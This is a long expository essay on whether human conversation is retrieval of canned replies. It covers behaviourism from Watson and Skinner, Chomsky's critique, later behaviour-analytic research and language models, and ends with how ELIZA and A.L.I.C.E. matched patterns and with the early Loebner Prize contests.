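# Is human conversation just retrieval of canned responses? Behaviourism, the choice of a reply and the concept of intelligence

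## What does it mean to say that conversation is canned responses?

To say that human conversation is retrieval of canned responses is to say that people talk by using replies they had ready, whole, before the conversation began, without composing them. The idea draws on behaviourism, the family of views that explain or define mental life through behaviour and its circumstances rather than inner processes. Builders of conversational programs returned to the idea when they saw how well a program could converse using prepared answers, and at least one of them concluded that people, for the most part, are not really intelligent.

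Two strangers at a bus stop can make small talk with hardly a thought. One says good morning and so does the other. One remarks that it has turned cold, and the other agrees and supposes it will last. Then one asks, "Did you see the game last night?", and the other, who never watches sport, says, "No, who won?" Richard Wallace, the programmer who built the chatbot A.L.I.C.E., gave that answer every time as a teenager in America, as he recalled in a 2002 interview on the technology news site Slashdot, *Dr. Richard Wallace, part 2*. The topics of small talk also tend to come in a certain order. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, by the programmer Jason Hutchens (1997), lists those that strangers usually cover, in sequence: their names, where they live, the friends they share, the weather, sport, and so on down to music and hobbies. The paper gives no count to support the order, but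 the order is a familiar one.

Now suppose that the bus does not come, and the one who asked about the game says: "You told me you had to be at the hospital by three. If I drove you as far as the bridge, could you manage the rest on that foot?" "No, who won?" will not do, and neither will any other phrase that fits questions in general. The person with the bad foot has to recall the earlier remark about the hospital, have some idea how far it is from the bridge, and judge whether the foot can manage the walk. They may well reply with a stock phrase, "Yes, thank you", but they still have to work out whether to say that or "No, it's uphill".

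### Three claims that travel together

People who call talk canned usually mean several things at once, and each of them could be true while the others were false.

One meaning is that speakers store whole replies and repeat them unchanged. Nobody doubts that people store words and many phrases, so the claim is interesting only if the stored units are as long as replies. Sentences that are only partly stored count against it. Someone who asks "How long have you lived in Leeds?" may have stored the frame of the question and added the name of the town, which makes the question less than a canned response.

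Another claim, made by Wallace, is that most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that each reply depends only on the last remark. He based this on his experience with his chatbot. He made exceptions for highly structured talk, as in courtrooms and classrooms, and for questions, because someone who asks a question must remember it to respond sensibly to a bare "Yes". The casual conversation he had in mind was at parties, where he believed people seldom go beyond stimulus and response.

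The boldest claim is that nothing inside the speaker chooses the reply. This doesn't follow from the other two claims, that the reply is already stored and that the last remark triggers it, because one remark may have several stored replies. The same person may answer "How are you?" with "Fine, thanks" to a cashier and "Don't ask" to a sister. Response selection is whatever process determines which reply the speaker gives on a particular occasion. Someone who denies that speakers choose must either locate that process outside them, in their past and their present surroundings, or say that it is too simple to count as choosing.

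Imaginary cases show that the three claims are distinct. A diplomat who only recites prepared statements stores every reply but may still choose among them with great cunning. A person who could remember only the last sentence would give stateless replies, yet might compose each one afresh. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up everything it says in an enormous list but takes account of the whole conversation so far. So the plentiful evidence that people repeat themselves is relevant mainly to the claim about storage, and hardly affects the other two.

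### Three things called behaviourism

Behaviourists have a reputation for holding all of this. Whether they did depends on which behaviourists one means, because the word covers a range of loosely related views. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* lists eight marks of behaviourist views, none of which is shared by all behaviourists and only by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* divides behaviourism into three types, which is more useful for thinking about conversation.

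Methodological behaviourism is the rule that psychologists should study what people and animals do and leave their private experience out of the science. *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (Watson, 1913) is the classic statement of this rule. John B. Watson was attacking psychologists who worked by introspection, training observers to report on their own sensations. He complained that when two laboratories disagreed, each could blame the other's observers, whereas a physicist would have checked the apparatus. He wanted a psychology that aimed to predict and control behaviour, in which "given the stimuli the response can be predicted". He wrote that the psychology of an educated European would take him several lifetimes, though he would study it in much the same way as he had studied seabirds. A psychologist can follow Watson's rule at the bus stop by recording which remarks follow which,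 while believing that the strangers compose every word.

Psychological behaviourism is a theory of why organisms behave as they do, and its best-known form is that of the American psychologist B. F. Skinner. Its simplest ancestor is Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs, in which a bell that had often accompanied food came to make the dogs salivate by itself. Skinner was more interested in behaviour that no particular stimulus forces out of the animal. If a hungry rat happens to press a lever while a light is on, and food appears, the rat becomes more likely to press the lever when the light is on. Skinner called behaviour that its consequences make more or less likely in this way an operant. He wrote a book applying the theory to talk, where it would explain "No, who won?" by the occasions on which that answer, or something like it, had been well received. He accepted that things go on inside people,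 but he thought that inner processes were themselves behaviour in need of explanation, and so no help in explaining the rest. Of the three behaviourisms, this one comes nearest to the claim that speakers do no choosing, since it holds that their history and surroundings select the reply.

Analytical behaviourism is a philosophical thesis about what mental words mean. It holds that to credit someone with a belief is to say how that person tends to behave in various circumstances. People usually count Gilbert Ryle among its defenders and, with more dispute, the later Ludwig Wittgenstein. If a man believes that he has a dental appointment at two, then on this analysis his belief is a set of tendencies, including the tendency to turn up at two, rather than a hidden item in his head that sends him to the dentist.

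The analysis faces two objections. The first is that the man's arriving at two shows that he believes in the appointment only if he also wants to keep it, and "want" is another mental word, so the translation into plain behaviour never seems to finish. The second is about causes, and Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, illustrates it with a jealous man called Brad. We would ordinarily say that Brad behaves jealously because he feels jealous. But if his jealousy simply is his tendency to behave that way, it cannot also cause that tendency, since nothing causes itself.

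Skinner combined all three in what he called radical behaviourism, but they are logically separate. The difference between a theory of what causes behaviour and a thesis about what mental words mean matters a good deal to the argument about intelligence.

### A test that looks only at replies

Much of that argument has been about the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game instead. In his first version, a man and a woman in another room type answers to an interrogator's questions, and the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the form now usual, in which a judge questions a person and a machine,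 knowing that one of them is a machine. The machine tries to pass as the person, while the person tries to help the judge. The judge may ask about anything, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a long addition and a chess problem. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. These figures were a forecast, and the same test can be run with stricter ones. People now disagree about whether language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, have passed the test and, as Rapaport (2026) notes, about whether passing would make them intelligent. The judge sees only the replies, not how either player arrived at them.

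### The argument and the ways out of it

From the claim that talk is canned, an argument about intelligence follows in three steps.

1. People converse by giving stored responses.
2. A thing that only gives stored responses is not intelligent.
3. So people are not intelligent, or else the word "intelligent" is empty.

"Intelligent" here means something like having thought or reason at all, as Block says of discussions of the Turing test, rather than the sense in which one pupil is more intelligent than another. The conclusion is therefore that people do not think, or that the word never described anything.

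In the first part of his interview, Slashdot's *Alicebot Creator Dr. Richard Wallace Expounds*, Wallace reported that almost everything people had ever said to his program fell into about 45,000 categories, a tiny number compared with all the things they could have said. This is the strongest evidence he offers for the opening premise. It shows that people said similar things to a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether each of them had the remark stored or put it together on the spot.

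There are two reasons to believe that something that only gives stored responses is not intelligent. The first is that sooner or later somebody will ask a question the stock doesn't cover, like the one about the hospital and the bridge, and the speaker will say something stupid. Any behaviourist can accept this reason, because it is about behaviour. The second is that retrieval is the wrong sort of process, so the thing would not be intelligent even if its replies were always good. An analytical behaviourist cannot accept this, because on that view a word like "intelligent" describes what a thing is apt to do, whatever goes on inside it. Someone who takes the premise about people from Skinner, and defends the other premise by saying that retrieval is the wrong process, therefore combines behaviourism with a view its opponents hold. That is legitimate, but the conclusion then doesn't follow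 from behaviourism alone.

One response is to accept the conclusion, as Wallace did. In Slashdot's *Dr. Richard Wallace, part 3*, he said he was prepared to accept that humans are, "for the most part, not 'really intelligent'". He put the share of automatic machinery in most people at 99 per cent or even 99.999999 per cent, with creativity and self-awareness as the rest. The other half of the conclusion, that the word "intelligent" is empty, can mean two things. The word might have a clear meaning but apply to nobody, like "witch". Wallace suggested something similar about consciousness, which he thought might be abandoned like the celestial spheres of medieval astronomy. Or "intelligent" might have no meaning at all, but then the premise that uses it would have none either, and the argument would lose one of its steps.

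One can also grant that people retrieve their replies and deny that this makes them unintelligent. Some philosophers would do so because they think behaviour is what counts. Block reads Michael Dummett as holding that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language would have as good a claim as a human being to know what its words mean, however different its insides. Another argument does not depend on behaviour. Perhaps people fixed the meaning of "intelligent" by applying it to one another, so that the word refers to whatever goes on in human heads, and if retrieval goes on there then retrieval is intelligence. Block considered this possibility when he asked what he would say if human beings turned out to work like his list-searching machine. He was not sure, but he wrote that on this theory of the word he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent, just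 as an atheist would have to admit that God existed if he himself turned out to be God. He did not think that either admission conceded much.

Block's main reply was that people do not work like that. He pointed out that nobody has recorded in advance the remarks a reader of his paper might come across, along with the reader's answers, and put the recordings in the reader's brain. He added that the experiments in any journal of cognitive psychology, though crude, were overwhelming evidence against the idea. He allowed that human thinking is probably more mechanical than some people like to believe, but he was arguing against a complete list that covers every possible conversation. Someone who holds, with Wallace, that most party talk is ready-made can accept all his arguments against such a list.

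The opening premise can be read in two ways. If it means only that speakers store their replies, the diplomat with the prepared statements satisfies it, and so perhaps does the person at the bus stop who says "Yes, thank you". But the next premise is about things that *only* give stored responses, and the diplomat also chooses, so the conclusion does not follow. If the opening premise also means that nothing in the speaker does any choosing, the conclusion does follow, but examples of familiar phrases cannot establish that premise, however many there are. A defender of the argument has to show that people lack, or hardly ever use, whatever would let them decide between "Yes, thank you" and "No, it's uphill".

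## What did behaviourists say about how people talk?

Watson thought that talking was a habit of the body. In *Behaviorism: The Modern Note in Psychology* (1929), his side of a debate with the psychologist William McDougall, he wrote that "saying is doing" and that speech, aloud or silent, was as objective a kind of behaviour as baseball. He asked of anything a person did whether he could describe it in terms of stimulus and response, and he counted bodily states such as hunger among the stimuli. He believed that a baby starts life with many small reactions, which he called squirmings, and that conditioning attaches these to new stimuli, as Pavlov attached salivation to a bell. Conditioning can also attach several of them to one stimulus. Watson's example is a husband who sees his wife come into the room, rises, bows and offers her a chair. He thought that chains of such responses could explain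 even adults' most complicated habits.

In *The Unconscious of the Behaviorist*, Watson wrote that words become substitutes for things through "verbal conditioning", so that each word calls out the same response as the object it names. A case he described in the debate with McDougall is hard to reconcile with this. A toddler had a conditioned fear of goldfish. While the bowl was out of sight, adults could get the child to say "Nice fish, fish won't bite", but when they brought the bowl back, the child was as frightened as ever. If the word "fish" had called out the same response as the fish, the child could hardly have said it so calmly.

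Watson also held that much of what we call thinking is talk too quiet to hear. In *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?* (1920), he denied that thinking was only silent speech, since "a whole man thinks with his whole body", but he thought silent speech was the largest part of it. His evidence was thin. His colleague Karl Lashley had recorded people's tongue movements and found that thinking a sentence after whispering it produced a smaller tracing of the same shape. When Lashley gave people other work to do between the whisper and the thought, the resemblance disappeared.

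Watson sorted thinking by how much of it was new. At one end is the "mere unwinding of vocal habits", as when someone repeats a hymn or says that two and two equal four. Further along, a person recalls a half-forgotten stanza after some hesitation. At the far end, a man who has suddenly lost his job and his money must work out in words, within hours, what to do next. So Watson believed that people do more than recite, but he thought the man with the new problem was trying one thing after another until something ended the search, as a rat does in a strange maze.

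Watson tested this on a visiting colleague. A shallow nickel pan, bent into a half circle at one end, stood on a stand in the passage outside the bathroom. The colleague had no idea what it was, and Watson asked him to work it out aloud. He considered an invalid's table, but the pan couldn't hold a tray of dishes. He wondered whether the landlord was an inventor, then recalled that the landlord was a bank porter with enormous hands. On the second evening Watson told him that the landlord's wife was a hairdresser. The next morning, after his bath, he thought of a device for weighing a baby, but remembered that the couple had no baby. Then he saw that the curve would fit a person's neck, with the hair spread over the pan.

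Watson saw his colleague's guessing as the same kind of search a rat makes, and the colleague did make false starts. But his guesses about the pan were sensible, and he gave up each one for a reason he could state. Trial and error may explain why he stopped when he did, but it doesn't explain why he made those particular guesses, and an account of response selection would have to explain that.

### Skinner's kinds of talk

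Skinner (1957) tried to give a behaviourist account of speech in *Verbal Behavior*, which he began drafting in 1934. He built the book around the operant, which is behaviour shaped by its consequences. Pavlov's bell makes a dog salivate, but a light in a rat's cage only marks an occasion on which pressing a lever has been rewarded before. Skinner thought that speech was like pressing the lever, except that the reward comes through other people. Someone who walks to the tap can get water directly, but someone who says "Water, please" gets it only if a listener fetches it.

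Skinner classified utterances by the circumstances that bring them about, so one word can belong to several kinds. When a thirsty man says "Water", this is a *mand*: a particular consequence has rewarded it in the past, and a present want makes it likely. Questions are mands too, since the reward for asking is an answer. When a hiker looks down into a valley and says "Water", that is a *tact*, a response that some object, event or property makes likely. The hiker need not be thirsty, because listeners reward tacts with thanks or attention. A child who says "water" because her teacher has just said it gives an *echoic* response, and if she reads the word off a sign it is a *textual* one. If someone asks her what fish swim in and she says "Water", that is an *intraverbal*, a response to other words that does not reproduce them.

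Skinner's theory comes closest to canned conversation in its account of the intraverbal. Examples of intraverbal behaviour are reciting the alphabet and answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, or "Fine, thanks" when asked how you are.

Skinner's account also includes the *audience* and the *autoclitic*. Listeners are part of the circumstances that shape what a person says, because different listeners have rewarded different remarks in the past. This would be Skinner's explanation for the person who says "Fine, thanks" to a cashier and "Don't ask" to a sister. An autoclitic is a piece of talk that depends on the speaker's own other talk and alters its effect on the listener. "I think" and "I'm told" are autoclitics because they indicate how far the listener can rely on the rest. Skinner also treated much of grammar as autoclitic. The order of the words in "The boy tickled the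 girl" shows who did what, and a speaker who has learned the pattern can put new names into it.

Most remarks have more than one cause. The introduction to the 2020 edition of Skinner's book gives the example of someone ordering coffee in a restaurant. The order looks like a plain mand, but the smell of the coffee, the word on the menu, the waitress's question and another customer's recent order may all help cause it.

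The analysis can be applied to a conversation between the two people at the bus stop, one of whom has a bad foot. The driver asks, "Could you walk from the bridge on that foot?" The question is a mand, which an answer will reward. He would not have asked it if nobody were there. "That foot" is a tact, because the sight of the limp makes him mention it. The other replies, "From the bridge? No, I think it's uphill." "From the bridge" is an echoic. "I think" is an autoclitic and warns the driver that the rest may be wrong. "Uphill" is harder to place, because the hill is out of sight. Skinner would trace it to earlier occasions on which this person climbed the road or heard someone describe it, and to the driver's word "bridge", which prompts it now. "Then I'll take you to the door," says the driver. "Then" ties his offer to what he has just heard, and similar offers have earned him gratitude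 before. The other's "Thank you" is an intraverbal that almost anyone would say to almost any offer, and it is the only one of the four remarks that looks entirely canned.

### Why this reply and not another

The person with the bad foot might have said "Yes, thank you" instead. Skinner's explanation has two parts, one about the past and one about the present. In the past, remarks that had good results in certain circumstances became more likely when similar circumstances recurred. Skinner likened this to natural selection, and later called it selection by consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in both cases, what looks like planning for the future is the result of what has already worked, so nobody has to foresee that a long neck or a polite answer will be useful.

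In Skinner's account, a speaker's present circumstances determine which remark they make, out of those that past experience has made likely. Skinner defined the "strength" of an operant as the probability that the speaker will produce it in given circumstances, and he held that influences on strength add up. The 2020 introduction illustrates this with a series of weak hints: president, Virginia, false teeth, cherry tree. Any one of them would probably leave an American silent, but together they prompt the reply "George Washington". At the bus stop, years of accepting kind offers strengthen "Yes, thank you", the sore foot and earlier walks up the road strengthen "No", and the person gives whichever reply is stronger.

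Speakers can also hold back or revise what they are about to say. Skinner called this "editing" and treated it as a further activity of the speaker, according to a summary of the book from the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014). He explained a speaker's habits of editing by their history, not by an independent self. He also rejected intelligence as an explanation. In a 1971 lecture, he compared writing a poem to having a baby. A mother does not originate the genes she passes on, and he thought a poet does not originate the poem either, since each is a place where a history comes together.

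Skinner accepted the boldest claim about canned talk, that no chooser inside the speaker picks the reply, but he rejected the idea that replies are kept in a store. He complained that people imagine a vocabulary as "a warehouseful of inanimate tools from which the speaker makes appropriate selections". He preferred the term "repertoire", meaning what a person is apt to say under various conditions. He wrote that asking where a remark is when nobody is making it is like asking where your knee-jerk is when the doctor isn't tapping your knee. He allowed that a single operant could be a whole phrase or proverb, such as "Haste makes waste", or just one speech sound, and he thought that only a study of the individual speaker could show which units that person used.

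For these reasons "stimulus-response machine" is a poor description of Skinner's speaker. It fits Watson fairly well, at least in his debate with McDougall. *About Behaviorism* (Skinner, 1974) lists among common mistakes about Skinner's position the claim that he reduced behaviour to a set of responses to stimuli and so made people into robots or puppets. His objection is fair. On his account, a remark has no single trigger, and the same words from the driver could draw different replies from two people, or from one person on two days. Replies also depend on everything that has happened to the speaker, including what the speaker has just said, whereas Wallace thought party talk was stateless.

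But to use this account of selection to predict the reply "No, it's uphill", one would need to know, before the person spoke, how strong each possible reply was. Skinner listed signs of strength, such as speaking loudly, answering fast, or saying something in unsuitable circumstances, but most of these can be observed only after the person has spoken or failed to speak.

### Chomsky's dilemma

The linguist Noam Chomsky centred his attack on this weakness. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) accepted that words like "stimulus" and "reinforcement" (the strengthening of behaviour by its consequences) have a reasonably clear meaning when a rat presses a bar for food. But he argued that Skinner's claims about speech are mostly false if these words keep their strict laboratory meaning. With looser meanings, he argued, the claims may be true, but they only restate in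 technical language what everybody already says with words like "want", "mean" and "believe".

Chomsky's best-known example is a remark made in front of a painting. Skinner had said that a viewer who responds "Dutch" does so under the control of very subtle properties of the picture. But the viewer might equally have said "Clashes with the wallpaper", "Tilted" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Chomsky wrote that for each of these, Skinner could only say that some other property of the picture was in control. A picture has so many properties that Skinner can always find one, but he can identify it only after hearing the remark, so it doesn't help us predict what the viewer will say. Chomsky added that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" when neither was present.

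Chomsky treated reinforcement in the same way. Skinner had defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens the behaviour it follows, so the law that reinforcers strengthen behaviour is true by definition and we learn nothing from it. The substantial claim is that nobody learns to talk, or goes on talking, without reinforcement. But in Skinner's examples, a child reinforces itself by making a noise like an aeroplane, and a writer is reinforced by readers who may live centuries later. Chomsky concluded that if a person can be reinforced by something that hasn't happened yet, "X is reinforced by Y" means little more than that X wants or likes Y.

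Chomsky also objected to the term "strength". If loud, quick repetition shows that a response is strong, then a visitor who looks at a picture in silence and finally murmurs "Beautiful" has given a very weak response, though it might please the picture's owner just as much as a loud, repeated one.

An episode from Skinner's life fits Chomsky's argument. First Things' *B. F. Skinner Is Back* recounts how the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead once challenged Skinner to explain the sentence "No black scorpion is falling upon this table". Skinner was stumped, but in an epilogue to *Verbal Behavior* he suggested that the scorpion stood for behaviourism, which the two men had been discussing. That reading is clever and may be right, but nobody could have used it to predict that Whitehead would mention a scorpion.

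We can partly answer the complaint about the painting, because sometimes we can identify a stimulus in advance. An experimenter could hang the picture crooked for half the visitors and count how many in each half say "Tilted". If more do so when it hangs crooked, then its crookedness is a cause of the remark, and the experimenter knew about it before anyone spoke. We can answer the charge that the law of reinforcement is empty in a similar way, by checking whether praise that strengthens one habit also strengthens another. But neither test helps us predict "Remember our camping trip last summer?" That would require knowing what the two people had done together and what each had been thinking about that morning. Skinner's terms have a definite content when someone can arrange the circumstances and watch what happens. In most ordinary conversation nobody can do this, and his terms offer only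 a way of interpreting a remark.

Chomsky accepted that what a person says depends on their past experience and on what they are like. He wrote that anyone who studies behaviour from the outside is looking for the function that leads from the history of inputs to the present response, so saying this only defines the problem. He and Skinner disagreed about how complicated that function is and how much of the complication lies in the organism. Skinner thought that the speaker contributed little and that a few principles from the animal laboratory would be enough. Chomsky expected that predicting what someone says would require knowing how they process information and organise behaviour. On this view, a history of rewards might well be among the reasons someone says "No, it's uphill", but a psychologist who knew that history would still have to find out what the speaker did with it.

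### Replies to Chomsky, and sentences nobody taught

Skinner wrote no formal reply to Chomsky's review, though he talked about it in his 1971 lecture. The best-known defence came in 1970 from the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale. *News Flash*, a blog post by the Association for Behavior Analysis International, still calls his paper "brilliant". MacCorquodale argued that *Verbal Behavior* put forward the hypothesis that the ordinary laws of behaviour are enough to explain speech, and that being untested did not make this hypothesis false. He also objected that Chomsky had spent pages attacking a theory Skinner did not hold, in which a reward works by reducing a drive such as hunger.

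That second objection is partly right. Chomsky described rats that explored a maze without food and later, when food appeared, made far fewer errors than rats that had not explored it. This is evidence against the idea that animals learn only when something reduces a drive, but Skinner rejected that idea too, as Chomsky noted. But Chomsky also mentioned the child of immigrants who picks up a new language in the street, with perfect pronunciation, while highly motivated parents never manage it. Skinner's defenders can answer that other children's reactions are enough reinforcement, but they then need to explain why the same reactions do less for the parents.

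Since MacCorquodale wrote, behaviour analysts have done a good deal of work with Skinner's categories, much of it in teaching children with autism or delayed speech. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) cites a count of 369 empirical studies of Skinner's verbal operants between 2004 and 2016, and another of 72 experiments on intraverbals alone between 2015 and 2020. These studies show that the categories are useful, but few were designed to test whether Skinner's principles are enough to explain a conversation between adults.

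In a small 2007 experiment on intraverbals, for example, Luis Antonio Pérez-González and colleagues worked with two children who had developmental disorders related to autism. They taught each child to answer questions such as "What is the opposite of hot?" and then, without further teaching, asked the reverse, in this case the opposite of cold. At first the children could not answer, so the experimenters taught them that answer too and moved on to a new pair of words. After enough pairs, both children began to answer the reversed question without being taught it.

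A result from two children can't show how most people learn opposites, but it bears on Chomsky's charge that Skinner's terms merely paraphrase everyday ones. If we think in everyday terms about knowing what a word means, most of us would expect a child who knows that cold is the opposite of hot to know the reverse too. Skinner's classification treats the two answers as separate responses that a child may have to learn separately, and at first these children did. Here the technical terms led to a correct expectation that differed from the everyday one.

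The end of the experiment is harder for Skinner to explain, because the children gave answers that nobody had rewarded. New utterances have long been a problem for theories that explain talk as a product of past responses. Skinner could account for some of them. A child who can already echo the sounds of her language can say a new word the first time she hears it, and she can use a familiar sentence pattern with words she has never put in it before. The reversed opposites seem to need something more, because neither echoing nor a familiar pattern determines which word the child should give.

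Relational frame theory is the best-known attempt by behaviour analysts to provide it. It builds on a finding by Murray Sidman, who in 1971 taught a severely disabled boy of seventeen to match twenty spoken words to their printed forms. The boy could already match the spoken words to pictures and name the pictures himself. After the training he could also match the printed words to the pictures and read them aloud, although Sidman had taught him neither skill. The printed word "cat" doesn't resemble the animal or the sound, but the boy had somehow connected the printed words to the pictures through the spoken words.

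Steven Hayes and his colleagues proposed that relating things is itself an operant. *Naming, Stimulus Equivalence and Relational Frame Theory* explains that a child learns it from many different examples, until a cue such as "same as", "opposite" or "more than" is enough to get the child to relate things they have never related before. The relation need not depend on anything visible. For example, a child who has learned that a small coin is worth more than a large one, and that a third coin is worth more than the small one, can say without being told that the third is worth more than the large one. On this theory, the two children in the 2007 experiment learned more than a list of opposites, because enough examples taught them to treat "opposite" as working in both directions.

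This gives behaviour analysts a reply to the charge that they can explain only repetition. It also brings them somewhat closer to their critics, because on this account the child has learned a pattern with places to fill. Such a pattern is hard to tell apart from a rule, and Skinner's opponents had always said that speakers must have rules. Hayes and his colleagues would answer that the pattern has a history of reinforcement like any other operant. That may be true, but it concerns how the child acquired the pattern, and Chomsky was also asking what the child does with it.

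Some recent behaviourist studies look at what happens between question and answer. *An Auditory–Vocal Package for Story Recall in Chinese Children with Autism* describes a method for teaching children to retell stories, in which they rehearse the story aloud. The experimenters then asked questions that reversed the ones they had taught, with mixed results. They suggest that rehearsal may supply extra prompts, which make the right answer more likely than its competitors. On this account, the speaker does something to arrive at a reply. Cognitive psychologists would call it using memory, and the experiment does not show which description is better.

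### The argument since language models

Programs that learned to converse from enormous amounts of text have brought Skinner back into discussion. *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner’s Approach to Language?*, a 2025 preprint, argues that these programs undermine Chomsky's framework by showing that language can be learned from experience and that reinforcement plays a crucial part. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) recommends returning to Skinner and the linguist Michael Halliday, who both treated language as a skill shaped by a person's surroundings.

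The psychologist Howard Gardner is a more surprising convert, though only a partial one. As a young man he cheered Chomsky's attacks on Skinner, who later became his neighbour and used to tell him that one day he would see through "all this cognitive baloney". Gardner (2026), in *Could B.F. Skinner—the archetypical behaviorist psychologist—have been right*, says that artificial intelligence has made him reconsider. If a program can learn so much from examples alone, he is less sure that children need a special mental organ for language.

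The programs weaken one argument against Skinner by showing that it is possible to learn to produce fluent, novel sentences without a built-in grammar. They don't show that children learn this way. In a response that Gardner prints, the psychologist Steven Pinker estimates that a model's training text contains about ten trillion words, and doubts that a model trained on only as many words as a child hears would be clever. The behaviour analysts' own *News Flash* agrees that training computers on huge amounts of text shows little about how people learn. It is more encouraged by a program that learned to connect some words with objects from 61 hours of recordings from a camera on one small boy's head. That amount of experience is much closer to a child's, but matching words to objects is a small part of conversation.

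The claim about reinforcement faces Chomsky's old dilemma. Language models first learn by predicting the next word of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model whenever its prediction is poor. Developers then usually reward whole replies that people or other programs have judged to be good. This second stage resembles Skinner's experiments, since the model produces something and a consequence makes it more or less likely to do so again. The first stage is reinforcement only if the word covers any correction of an error, and in that case the models support Skinner largely because of how we define it.

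The inner workings of language models don't fit behaviourism any better. *B. F. Skinner Is Back* recalls that Seymour Papert, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, said of the neural networks of the 1980s that one needs to think only of stimulus, response and a feedback signal to operate them. This fairly describes training a network from the outside. Pinker answers that today's models are "certainly not stimulus-response machines", because their processing between question and reply is elaborate and, in his view, cognitive. This would not have troubled Skinner much, because he never denied that things go on inside a speaker, only that they explain what the speaker does. But a language model's developers can run it twice with the same history and the same question, change something inside it the second time, and get a different reply, so what happens inside does help explain the reply.

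## How far can a program get with stored replies?

The chatbots that existed long before language models were simple enough that a reader can follow how they arrived at each reply. The first was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Weizenbaum (1966) explained its method in *ELIZA* by imagining a foreigner with a good ear who knows very little English. When someone tells him "I am very unhappy these days", he understands only "I am", but he wants to seem interested, so he answers "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He needs only a rule that replaces "I am" with "How long have you been" and repeats the rest.

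ELIZA had a list of such rules, each attached to a keyword. The program scanned what the user typed, picked the keyword with the highest rank, split the sentence around it, and put some of the pieces into a stock phrase, swapping "you" and "I" where necessary. It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an all-purpose remark or reused something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user who has been talking about her father types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA prints "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you ...".

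Many of these replies were only partly canned. As with "How long have you lived in Leeds?", the program stored a frame and filled in the rest from the conversation. But ELIZA needed no information about what the words meant. Weizenbaum hid this by giving it the part of a psychiatrist, who can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption. So when a person finds a conversation with a chatbot satisfying, that is partly because of what the person reads into it.

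ELIZA spread mostly through imitations. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) trace two of them in *ELIZA Reanimated*. One travelled between universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. The other was a couple of pages long, and a hobbyists' magazine printed it in 1977 for readers to type into their home computers. Weizenbaum's own code remained among his papers until 2021. Lane and colleagues got it running again in December 2024, on a program that imitates the original computer.

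### How A.L.I.C.E. found its replies

Richard Wallace's A.L.I.C.E. was ELIZA's most successful descendant. He got the idea from a camera he had connected to the internet, which visitors could steer by typing commands. The camera sometimes broke down, and people typed "You're stupid" at it, according to Clive Thompson's 2002 New York Times profile, *Approximating Life*. Wallace wondered what would happen if it could talk back. He put the first version of his chatbot online in November 1995.

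Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* describes the program's "brain" as about 41,000 *categories*, compared with about 200 in ELIZA. Each category pairs a pattern, which describes something a user might type, with a template, which specifies what the program does in response. In the simplest categories, the template is just a reply. For example, the pattern HELLO has the template "Hi there!" Patterns can also contain wildcards, symbols that stand for any word or string of words, so a single pattern can match every remark that begins "I need help".

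A template can also make the program rewrite the user's remark and look up the result. HOWDY and HOLA have no replies of their own, because their templates make the program look up HELLO instead. Similarly, the program turns "Do you know who Socrates is?" into "Who is Socrates?", and it splits a remark that starts with "Yes" into "Yes" and the rest, then joins the two replies. It can rewrite a remark several times. The authors therefore had to write each reply only once, however many ways there were of asking for it.

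The program also had a little memory. Authors could make a category apply only when the program's last sentence fit a certain pattern, so that "Yes" got the reply "What is your favorite movie?" if the program had just asked "Do you like movies?" This was enough for a knock-knock joke. Authors could also have the program store a few facts, such as the user's name, the current topic, or whom "he" referred to.

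Often several patterns fit the same remark, so the program needs an order of preference. It stores its patterns in a tree that branches word by word, and works through the remark from the first word. At each point it tries a wildcard written as an underscore, then the exact word, then a wildcard written as an asterisk. If a path doesn't lead to a match, the program backs up and tries the next one. A pattern that has a specific word is therefore chosen over one that has an asterisk in the same place, and the pattern that is just an asterisk is used only when no other pattern fits.

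Turing's request for a sonnet shows how these steps fit together. Suppose a user types "Please write me a sonnet on the subject of the Forth Bridge". The program first tries patterns that begin with an underscore, such as one for remarks ending in "mother", and these fail. It then matches "please" to a category that drops the word and looks up the remainder. This time it matches "write", "me", "a" and "sonnet", finds no closer match for "on the subject of the Forth Bridge", and matches the rest to an asterisk. The template for that pattern is "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Wallace had copied that answer from Turing's paper, and the program would have given it to anyone who asked in those words for a sonnet about anything else.

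Wallace thought the skill in writing for such a program lay in its default replies, which have to suit many different remarks. His reply to every remark beginning "I need help" was "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?", which fits whether the user is installing software or has a failing marriage. When nothing else matched, the program picked at random from a list that included "What's your sign?" and "Do you prefer books or TV?", to bring the user back to subjects it had replies for. If the driver at the bus stop had typed his question about the hospital and the bridge, he would probably have got one of these.

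### The Loebner contests

A.L.I.C.E. became well known through the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on the Turing test and paid for by the businessman Hugh Loebner. At the first contest, in Boston in 1991, the organisers limited the topic and tone of the conversations to give the programs a chance. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, by one of the referees, calls these limits "quite problematic". A program modelled on ELIZA won. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, won four of the first five contests, according to Loebner's list of winners. Jason Hutchens, who wrote the guide to passing the test by cheating, won in 1996.

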